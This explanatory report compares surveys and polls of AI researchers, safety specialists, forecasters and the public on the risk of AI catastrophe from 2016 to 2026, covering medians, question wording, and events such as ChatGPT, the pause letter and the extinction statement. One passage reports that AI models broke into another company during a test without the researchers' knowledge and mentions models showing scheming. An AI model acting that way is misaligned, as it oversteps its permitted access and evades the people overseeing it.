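# How expert and public judgments of AI catastrophe risk have shifted since 2022

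## What the surveys measure and what happened in 2022 and 2023

Since at least 2016, researchers have asked the people who build AI whether it might destroy humanity, and pollsters now put similar questions to the general public. The subject reached a wide audience after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. "AI catastrophe" refers here to the outcomes in these questions: human extinction, permanent loss of human control over the future, and mass death caused by AI. The exact definition varies between surveys, so one person could give each a different answer without contradiction. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the research group AI Impacts included a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This was the second wave of a survey the group first ran in 2016. The polling company YouGov asked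 Americans in 2023 about "the end of the human race on Earth". A forecasting tournament held in 2022 used a threshold of fewer than 5,000 human survivors, according to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023).

### Who gives the answers

Published AI researchers are people with recent papers at leading AI conferences or journals. AI Impacts finds them through author lists. In 2022 it used the lists from NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it used those from six venues. Authors qualify whatever their speciality, so the group may include someone who has published on image compression and never thought about extinction risk. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

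Safety specialists work on preventing AI catastrophe, in research, policy or funding. AI Impacts lists surveys of them separately from surveys of AI experts in general, and the samples are small. One survey was sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Many specialists presumably chose the job because they already thought the danger was real, so a high estimate from them partly reflects who takes such jobs.

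Laboratory staff work for the companies that build the most capable models. They overlap with the other groups. The survey of 117 went to researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind as well as to non-profits, and an AI Impacts sample can include laboratory employees who publish at NeurIPS.

Superforecasters are generalists selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. In the 2022 tournament, they took part alongside specialists in various global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes superforecasters as having a record of accuracy over short time horizons, but whether that skill extends to forecasts for 2100 is an open question. There is also some doubt about how expert the tournament's experts were. AI Impacts notes that the organisers invited Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on its own survey, as an AI expert, though he was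 not one.

Treating these people as a single group of "experts" would hide most of the important differences between them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two AI scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The same survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A sample with more AI safety specialists will therefore show more concern, even if nobody has changed their mind.

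To survey the general public, YouGov draws respondents from a panel of people who have volunteered to take polls. It then weights their answers so that the sample matches the adult population on age, education, past vote and other traits.

Non-response bias may also affect the surveys. About 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022 answered at least part of the survey, and 15% did in 2023. If worried researchers are more or less likely to reply than unworried ones, the results will be skewed. This bias distorts comparisons over time less than single figures, as long as the same sort of people reply each time. That assumption became less safe after a year in which AI was constantly in the news.

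### Probabilities and levels of worry

Experts usually answer with a probability, such as 5%, while the public usually picks from a short list of options, such as "very concerned" or "somewhat concerned". Pollsters report the share of people who picked each option.

In 2023 the median researcher in the AI Impacts sample put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5%. In April of that year, 46% of American adults told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is an estimate of probability and the second is the share of people who were concerned. If every American had put the chance at 5%, and 46% of them had found that worrying, YouGov would have got the same result even though the public agreed with the median researcher.

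Concern also depends on both how likely people think an event is and how terrible they think it would be. When YouGov asked about both likelihood and concern, respondents distinguished between them to some degree. More of them thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity than thought the same of AI, but more were concerned about AI.

Grace and colleagues also report headcounts, such as the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more. These differ from poll results on public concern because no one asked the researchers whether they were concerned. Levels can be compared between researchers and the public only where a survey asks both groups the same question with the same answer options. Otherwise, we can compare only whether each group's answers rose, fell or stayed the same.

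The direction of the shift also depends on the kind of average. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 16%, mostly because of the one researcher who answered 64%. If the researcher who answered 10% changes to 30%, the mean rises to 20% but the median stays at 5%. The median can therefore stay the same even when many people who were already worried change their answers, while a change in the mean may be due to only a few people. Neither is the "true" figure, so a claim that experts have or have not shifted needs to specify which average it uses.

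### Wording, repetition and salience

AI Impacts has two survey questions that are easy to confuse. In the extinction-or-disempowerment question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause either outcome. In the long-run-impact question, they first assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Researchers who doubt that anyone will ever build such machines have to set that doubt aside for the second question, but not for the first. Extinction is only an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so respondents can also count lesser disasters in that category.

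To show change, surveys need to ask comparable samples the same question, in the same words, at different dates. Researchers answered the same long-run-impact question in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so those results can be compared. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed much the same population in 2019, but they reworded many questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so AI Impacts treats much of their data as not directly comparable.

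The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the size of existential risks from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of low-probability events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers a milder case. It adapted the extinction-or-disempowerment question for the audience of an event at Harvard University, adding a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" and offering ranges where AI Impacts had let people type any number. The audience's median answer before the event was about ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the gap to a self-selected audience, a different population, the new wording, the ranges and the more than two years between the surveys, but no one can say how much each contributed.

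Surveys of the public also differ in whether their questions are prompted. A prompted question names AI as a danger, as when YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity. An unprompted question leaves people to name dangers themselves. For example, a pollster might ask what could cause human extinction and record their answers. Prompting tends to raise the figures. YouGov asked people how concerned they were about humanity ending before it had mentioned any cause, and slightly fewer expressed concern than later did about AI ending it. That is illogical, since AI ending humanity is one way for humanity to end. YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, a known bias in which people find a specific story easier to believe than the general case that includes it.

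The context of a question can affect the answers, as its wording can, though it does not always. In its large poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about extinction after asking whether AI would overtake human intelligence and after another question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected, but the result hardly changed in a follow-up poll that dropped the question on intelligence, moved the one on risks to the end, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction and let people answer that it was impossible.

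Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter may sincerely say she is very concerned about extinction from AI, yet name prices when asked for the most important problem facing the country. YouGov's list of nine threats gives some indication of relative concern. Nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change all worried more people than AI did. But every item on the list is a way humanity could end, so it cannot show how much AI matters to people compared with everyday issues such as rent or hospitals.

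### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The events most often used to explain a change of opinion happened within a six-month period, although there were further incidents and warnings in 2026.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and asked users for feedback on its weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). According to an account that Willison (2023) reproduced, some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023).

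The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated eight days later and was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Other AI research could continue. The signatories also asked governments for measures including new regulators, oversight of large computing facilities and liability for harm.

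The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control of civilisation. Someone could have signed it only because they worried about propaganda and jobs.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Decoder, a technology news site, named researchers who had signed: Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; Gary Marcus, a critic of language models; and three people from Google's sister company DeepMind. It reported that no one from OpenAI had signed at that point. The Future of Life Institute says in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023)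 that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Bengio and Russell. It also acknowledges that pranksters added false names after the text leaked early, and that not every genuine signatory agreed with all of it. The count has since passed 31,000.

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign. His research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and one other colleague. CNN reported that on 1 May 2023 he confirmed he had left Google the week before so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, not to criticise the company. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) describes his concern about fake content, bad actors and jobs, and his view that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. In March he had also told CBS that he used to expect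 general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. This change in his expectations was about timing, not the odds of catastrophe.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, deadline or policy. The centre wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to show them how many others shared that concern.

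This time the signatories included the heads of the leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed, along with professors from Chinese universities, executives from Microsoft and Google, and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified each signature by email or personal contact, and no leader from Meta had signed. Time called the statement the most unified so far on the subject from AI experts and company heads.

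Both texts are weak evidence of a shift in expert opinion, because the lists of signatories don't show who declined to sign or when each signatory came to hold the view. Russell, for example, had set out his argument about the dangers of advanced AI in 2014, and AI Impacts was already asking other researchers about it in its 2022 survey, before ChatGPT was released.

### Which surveys give a baseline

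Only answers from before 30 November 2022 can show what people thought before ChatGPT.

| Date | Event or fieldwork |
|---|---|
| June to October 2022 | Tournament of superforecasters and experts (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | Survey of published AI researchers (AI Impacts) |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the pause letter; press coverage by 29 March |
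| Early April 2023 | Large poll of 20,810 US adults (YouGov) |
| 7 to 11 April 2023 | Follow-up poll of 1,000 US adult citizens (YouGov) |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton confirms that he has left Google |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| Autumn 2023 | Next survey of published AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) |

Published researchers have the best baseline, but the 2022 sample for one question is small. Of the 738 people who responded that year, each saw only some of the questions, and just 149 answered the extinction-or-disempowerment question, which was new. In 2023, 1,321 people answered it. The long-run-impact question had 559 answers in 2022 and was also asked in 2016, so it can also show whether opinion was already moving before ChatGPT. Neither question can separate the effects of ChatGPT, GPT-4, both public statements and Hinton's departure, because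 all of them came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The starting point for superforecasters is the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, counting both superforecasters and experts. A starting point for safety specialists is harder to establish. AI Impacts had found two surveys of them by May 2023, but one was designed to identify which routes to catastrophe researchers thought most likely, not to estimate the probability of any catastrophe. The starting point therefore has to be the other survey, which received 44 replies.

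YouGov's concern question doesn't measure public opinion before ChatGPT. YouGov ran the large poll four months after the chatbot's release, when the pause letter was recent news, and respondents were told about the letter in a question before the one on extinction. The 46% figure therefore measures concern during these events, and later polls can show only how public concern changed afterward.

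## Four readings of how opinion changed

There is so little evidence from before ChatGPT that four accounts of what happened next are possible. The public may have grown alarmed while researchers' views stayed the same. Both groups may have become more worried, researchers later than the public. Perhaps neither group changed its mind much, and only attention to the subject rose and fell. Or the figures may be too poor to compare.

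Few people have argued for any of these readings in full. Most writers have discussed either researchers or the public, but not both, so each reading combines claims from several people.

### Divergence

The case for divergence starts from how little the researchers' answers have changed. Katja Grace, who has led every wave of the AI Impacts survey, writes in its methods *FAQ* that the median probability researchers give for human extinction or something similar "has always been at least 5%". She was writing before AI Impacts had published its 2024 results, so her statement covers 2016, 2022 and 2023.

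AI Impacts reported that between 2022 and 2023, on mostly identical questions, the dates by which researchers expected human-level AI moved much closer. Researchers as a group had changed their views on timing, but apparently not on danger, where the median hardly moved. This is probably the best argument for divergence, since a survey that was bad at picking up change would have missed the shift in timing too.

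Others go further and doubt that ordinary researchers worry much about extinction. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation, a UCL team describes its survey of thousands of researchers in industry, academia and government. The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and found "a very different story" from the headlines about AI "doomers". This doesn't contradict Grace, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as her biggest worry. The survey also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether researchers' views changed, though it supports the idea that press coverage misrepresents them.

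This reading is harder to establish for the public, about whom Grace makes no claim. ChatGPT plausibly introduced the idea of AI catastrophe to millions of people who had never considered it, whereas some researchers had been answering questions about it since 2016. But YouGov started asking about concern too late to show whether public fear jumped.

If expert and public opinion diverged, the researchers' median answer should stay level each time AI Impacts repeats a question, including in 2024. Polls that repeat a question to the public should show concern rising during 2023 and remaining higher afterwards. When a survey asks both groups the same question, the public should be more worried than the researchers, by a wider margin than before ChatGPT. A clear rise in concern among researchers in 2024 would be evidence against divergence over the whole period, though opinion could still have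 diverged in the first year.

### A joint rise

In September 2026 Bloomberg described how the mood had changed, in an account relayed by the Greek news site Insider.gr. For most of the previous two years the "doomers", who expect AI to end in catastrophe, had seemed to be losing the argument. Models had shown some worrying tendencies, such as scheming, but people were mostly interested in AI's economic promise and economic risks. Then in late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the head of one of the company's safety teams responded by saying publicly that AI could kill everyone. In Bloomberg's view, those two months might be remembered as the time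 when the doomers' fears entered public consciousness.

In *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the Los Angeles Times likewise reported that anxiety about AI "reached new highs" that week, and that a debate developers had been having for decades caught the attention of many non-experts.

For this to be a joint rise, researchers must have become more concerned too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, thinks they have. He describes a new survey as a sign that unease about the pace of AI is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners", since a majority of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* likewise refers to "growing concern" in surveys of researchers and safety experts.

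Neither claim is conclusive. Researchers might come to favour a slowdown because they have lost trust in the companies, without changing their estimate of the odds of catastrophe. The surveys NDTV goes on to cite each give a result for only one date, so they can't show growth.

Hanania, who doesn't hold this view, provides more useful evidence in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He quotes a survey from December 2024 in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%. This can be read as a rise from the earlier waves only if the question wording matches, because AI Impacts asks about extinction in several versions, and one of them had already produced a 10% median in 2022. Hanania concludes from the wide spread of answers that "the field can't agree on anything".

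The order of events is also more complicated than the public shifting first and researchers later. According to Bloomberg, much of the public caught on only in the summer of 2026, well after the survey that Hanania quotes. Public opinion might have shifted twice, in 2023 and again in 2026, with researchers' views shifting in between.

If concern rose in both groups, researchers' answers to the same questions should be higher in 2024 or later than in 2022 and 2023. The rise should appear in more than one version of the question, and preferably in both the median and the share of researchers who give high estimates. Public concern should also be higher at the end of the period than at the start, even if it dipped in between.

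### Changing attention, steady beliefs

Lakshya Jain, director of political data at the American magazine The Argument, discussed one of its polls with his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs in a recorded conversation, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). A quarter of registered voters in the poll thought AI could end humanity but did not rank it as an important issue. Jain and Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see AI affecting their own lives.

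Jain compared this with abortion. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected the right to abortion across the country. Polls had already shown that overturning it was unpopular, but in Jain's view they gave little sign beforehand of how badly it would hurt Republicans. An opinion can show up in polls for years and change nothing, then matter a great deal once events make it concrete. Yank-Jacobs worried that for AI the event would have to be a crisis. Exposure to AI may also matter. In the poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which already have the most contact with AI.

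SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, a blog post from October 2026, applies a similar argument to the previous month's warnings. It calls concern "a temperature reading, not a priority" and argues that belief in the risk rose after the warnings but behaviour did not change. Someone who sincerely expected AI to destroy humanity might sign a petition, boycott a company or vote on that issue alone, but people read the warnings and went back to using chatbots. Even the London protest in February 2026, which its organisers called the largest ever on AI safety, drew only a few hundred people.

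Behaviour is a doubtful measure of belief, though. One person giving up a chatbot doesn't change the odds of extinction, so someone might be fully convinced of the danger and carry on as before because she sees no action that would help. SmarterArticles also points out that AI was missing from a Gallup survey of Americans' domestic worries, but Gallup didn't include AI as a category, so the survey can't show how many people would have chosen it.

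Jain and SmarterArticles are writing about the public, but their argument can be extended to researchers using a finding from AI Impacts. Researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as the whole sample. Grace uses this to show that worried respondents are not inflating the result. It also suggests that many researchers' answers are quick guesses, which could stay the same for years without reflecting a settled view. But Grace also notes that researchers who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so more thought does not seem to dispel the worry.

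Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, said in the same conversation that the public is still forming its opinion of AI and that "nothing is stable". Her view fits this reading less well. If she is right, people don't have a long-standing belief for the news to bring to the surface, and what looks like a burst of attention could be the start of a lasting change.

If only attention changed, prompted questions should show fairly high concern from the first polls onwards, with jumps after big news stories, and these jumps should fade within months. Few people should name AI when a pollster asks an open question about the country's problems. Defenders of this reading can dismiss any rise in concern as temporary, so it is only worth testing if some result would count against it. A rise in public fear that lasted for a year or more, and that also pushed AI up the list of issues people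 vote on, should do so.

### Figures too poor to compare

Some critics think nobody can estimate the odds of extinction. Others think the surveys don't accurately measure what people believe. A reader can accept either complaint without the other, and the two have different implications for whether opinion changed.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes the fullest case against the estimates. Its authors published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in 2026 because they thought the numbers were "no more rigorous" than before. Forecasters usually work from similar past events. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of many similar drivers. Human extinction from AI has no such comparison group. Suggested comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about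 whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Forecasters can also use a reliable model of how something works, as astronomers can with asteroids, but there is no such model for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which a policymaker has no particular reason to accept.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that no one can score these forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more rigorous by asking for a precise outcome and a deadline, then waiting to see who was right, but this doesn't work when the outcome is everyone's death. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a similar objection in comments to CNN, carried by Scripps News: "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments."

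The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes the disagreement between forecasters as evidence of ignorance. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes two groups whose estimates of an AI catastrophe differ by more than a factor of ten, though the estimates were for different death tolls and dates. Véliz says predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University is just as sceptical of surveys of AI experts. BreezyScroll quotes Torres as saying that these surveys "don't have a good track record" of predicting breakthroughs.

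These are good reasons not to treat a median as the real chance of extinction, but weaker reasons to ignore a change in it. A survey can measure whether people hold a belief more strongly than they did, even if the belief is badly founded. Grace makes a related defence in the AI Impacts FAQ. She agrees that the estimates are rough, but says that people often assumed no one working in AI was worried, and that even uncertain guesses show this was wrong.

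Objections to the surveys themselves are more damaging to the comparison. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the views of several people whom AI Impacts invited to take part in 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them came from a "doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to questions, such as the one on long-run impact, that made respondents assume someone would build high-level machine intelligence. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspected that junior researchers with less email were more likely to reply. She also criticised the choice of conferences for leaving out the main ones on AI ethics.

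Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part, and regretted it. He complained that the survey asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace partly agrees, since it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction and how much to other disasters. This also makes trends harder to interpret, because the median could stay the same even if researchers pictured runaway machines in 2016 and engineered viruses in 2024.

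It is unclear which way the survey samples are biased. Critics of AI Impacts suspect that worried researchers are more likely to answer, which Grace disputes at length. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Public statements can also be self-promotional. Harford points out that people make predictions to get attention or build a reputation, and Véliz suspects that some in the industry use theirs partly as marketing. People answering an anonymous survey have less reason to promote themselves than people posting on social media.

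If the figures are as poor as these critics think, small changes in wording within one survey should change the answers more than the passage of several years does, and surveying a wider group should change the result. Pollsters working at the same time should also disagree about whether concern is rising or falling. If several of them asked comparable samples identical questions and found the same trend, the objection would be much weaker for that trend, though not for the gap between researchers and the public. Grace already has some evidence against the objection, since AI Impacts got similar answers about extinction after it expanded its survey from researchers at two publication venues to researchers at six.

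### Where the readings part

The readings can be right about different periods or different groups. Expert and public concern might have diverged in 2023 and risen together afterwards, or worry might be shallow among the public but not among safety specialists. The readings differ on five questions.

| Question | Divergence | Joint rise | Changing attention | Poor figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did researchers' estimates rise? | No | Yes, after the public's | Hardly | The surveys can't show small changes |
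| Did those closest to the work move further? | Possibly, but the wider field did not follow | Probably, and earlier | No, they were already worried | The samples are too small and self-selected |
| Did public fear rise, and did it last? | Yes, from 2023 | Yes, perhaps in two steps | Only in bursts | It depends on the wording |
| What caused the changes? | ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 | Better systems, then the incidents of 2026 | News coverage | Partly new samples and new questions |
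| Did the gap close? | No, it widened | It may have, as researchers caught up | There was never much of one | Only a shared question could show it |

Experts might have split, so it matters what those closest to the work think. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He seems to have changed his view, but as with Hinton in 2023, the change may concern timing more than the odds. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical than staff at leading laboratories that AI progress could become explosive. The interviews don't show whether this difference has grown.

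Incidents and warnings came close together in the summer of 2026, as they had in the spring of 2023, so their effects on opinion are just as hard to separate. Surveying the same people before and after a single event, or showing a warning to a random half of a sample, would provide better evidence.

The direction of each group's trend doesn't always show whether the gap between them has widened or narrowed. If the public's fear rose quickly and researchers' estimates rose slowly, both groups would be more worried than before and further apart.

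## Whether published AI researchers raised their estimates

Published AI researchers raised their estimates of catastrophe risk only slightly, and not until after 2023. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed them four times with nearly identical questions.

| Wave | Fieldwork | Venues | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 2061 |
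| Second | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 2060 |
| Third | October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 2047 |
| Fourth | December 2024 | The same six | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the results of the fourth wave in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 figures below come from a summary of the paper by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. They were more than 18 months old when the paper came out, so events in 2025 and 2026 cannot have affected them.

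The response rate to the AI Impacts survey fell from about 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. For the fourth wave, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

### No rise in the first year after ChatGPT

AI Impacts asks three versions of its extinction question, and each respondent sees only one. The general version is the extinction-or-disempowerment question. The loss-of-control version covers the same outcomes, but only when caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version, new in 2023, adds a 100-year limit to the general one. Respondents also answer the long-run-impact question, so nearly everyone gives two estimates of something like extinction.

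The table gives the median, then the mean, then the number of answers where known.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact: "extremely bad" | 5% median | 5%, 14% (559) | 5%, 9% (2,704) | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment | Not asked | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) | 10%, 18.3% |
| The same, through loss of control | Not asked | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) | – |
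| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) | – |

Answers to the general question barely changed between 2022 and 2023. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean rose by half a point, well within the sampling error for the 149 people who answered in 2022. The mean answer to the loss-of-control version fell by about a point.

Grace and colleagues report that, on the long-run-impact question, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The chance they gave to extremely good outcomes also fell a little, so researchers seem to have moved towards the middle of the scale rather than becoming more hopeful. The median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% both times, as it had been in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave.

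In 2023 the mean answer to the long-run-impact question was 9%, against 16.2% for the general question. This is odd, because the long-run-impact question covers a broader category and assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists, and both should make its estimates higher. Perhaps people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes give less to each than they would if they considered it alone.

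Researchers' risk estimates stayed the same, but they came to expect advanced AI much sooner. In 2022 they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060. Fourteen months later, that date had moved 13 years closer, to 2047. In the six years before 2022, it had moved by one year. The date by which machines could do every occupation moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116.

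These dates depend partly on the analysis. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, and it became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

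The 13-year shift is too large for such choices to explain, and it appears in both forms of the question. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year in which a given probability would be reached, and the other half for the probability by a given year. The second form reliably produces later dates. Yet the 2023 respondents who were asked that form put a 50% chance 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

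Shorter-term forecasts changed less. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 32 specific tasks across the two survey waves. On average, the expected date moved one year earlier, though for 11 of the tasks it moved later.

Someone could expect these machines 13 years sooner without thinking them more dangerous, because the general question has no deadline. A researcher who thinks the machines would be equally dangerous whenever they arrived has no reason to change her answer if they may arrive in 2047. But a researcher who thinks humanity needs decades to prepare now expects 13 fewer years for it, and she should be more worried. Perhaps few respondents think like her, or something else they saw that year reassured them by about the same amount. Many may also have answered the questions about timing and danger separately, without connecting the two.

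Researchers' beliefs about what would follow high-level machine intelligence were just as steady. One argument for expecting catastrophe is that AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves faster and faster, leaving people little time to react. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this "intelligence explosion" argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. In all three surveys, researchers gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made them expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, but apparently didn't change what they expected it to do.

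### The median doubles in 2024

Portfolio reports that the median answer to the extinction-or-disempowerment question was 10% in December 2024, up from 5%. This removes the doubt about the wording behind the figure Hanania quoted.

The median estimate can double even if only a few researchers change their answers. Suppose 100 researchers answer in round numbers, with 48 saying 10% or more and 52 saying 5% or less. The median is halfway between the 50th and 51st lowest answers, which are both 5%. If three of the people who said 5% change their answer to 10%, both middle answers become 10% and the median doubles. The other 97 answers are unchanged, and the mean rises by only 0.15 percentage points.

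One measure of how much the answers changed is the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more. For 2024, Portfolio gives a combined figure of 51% among the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions. For 2023, Grace and colleagues give a separate figure for each version, ranging from 41.2% to 51.4%.

Weighting the three versions of the question by their number of answers puts the combined share who said 10% or more in 2023 between 44% and 48%. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control version, the only one with a median of 10%. The other two had medians of 5%, so fewer than half of their respondents said 10% or more, and for one of the two the share was 41.2%. The rise to 51% was therefore between three and seven points, if AI Impacts divided respondents among the versions in similar proportions both times.

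The mean also rose, from 16.2% to 18.3% on the general question and from about 16.6% to 18.2% across all three versions. If answers were as widely spread in 2024 as in 2023, chance alone would produce a combined difference of that size about one time in 30. The three people in the example could not have raised the mean nearly that much, so either higher answers came from more researchers than it took to raise the median, or a few researchers gave much higher ones.

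The rise is probably real but small. Comparing answers to different questions makes it look much bigger. For example, the 51% is 13 points higher than the 38% from the 2023 question about long-run impact. Likewise, 26% of researchers in 2024 put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more, whereas only one in ten in 2023 gave that much probability to an "extremely bad" long-run impact.

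In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI, describes the new median as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". But respondents' estimates also included permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

Other answers from the fourth wave suggest only a modest change in attitude. AI Impacts asks researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 38% chose a faster pace than the current one and 35% a slower one. In 2024, 34% chose each. Within the slower group, support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, so those who already wanted a slowdown seem to want a stronger one. The share who thought society should give more priority to AI safety research was 70% in 2023 and 72%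 in 2024.

In 2016, only 47% of surveyed researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Grace and colleagues found that the share had grown by 2023, though only slightly since 2022, so most of the growth came before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey, gives a figure of 68%. That survey defined safety more broadly, to include making systems robust and trustworthy, so the figure isn't strictly comparable, but it fits this pattern. Researchers had come to take safety seriously years before their median estimate of extinction risk moved.

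### Can the survey detect a change this small?

A change in who replies could produce a rise of a few points. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's 2024 post about the third wave, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that many unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey.

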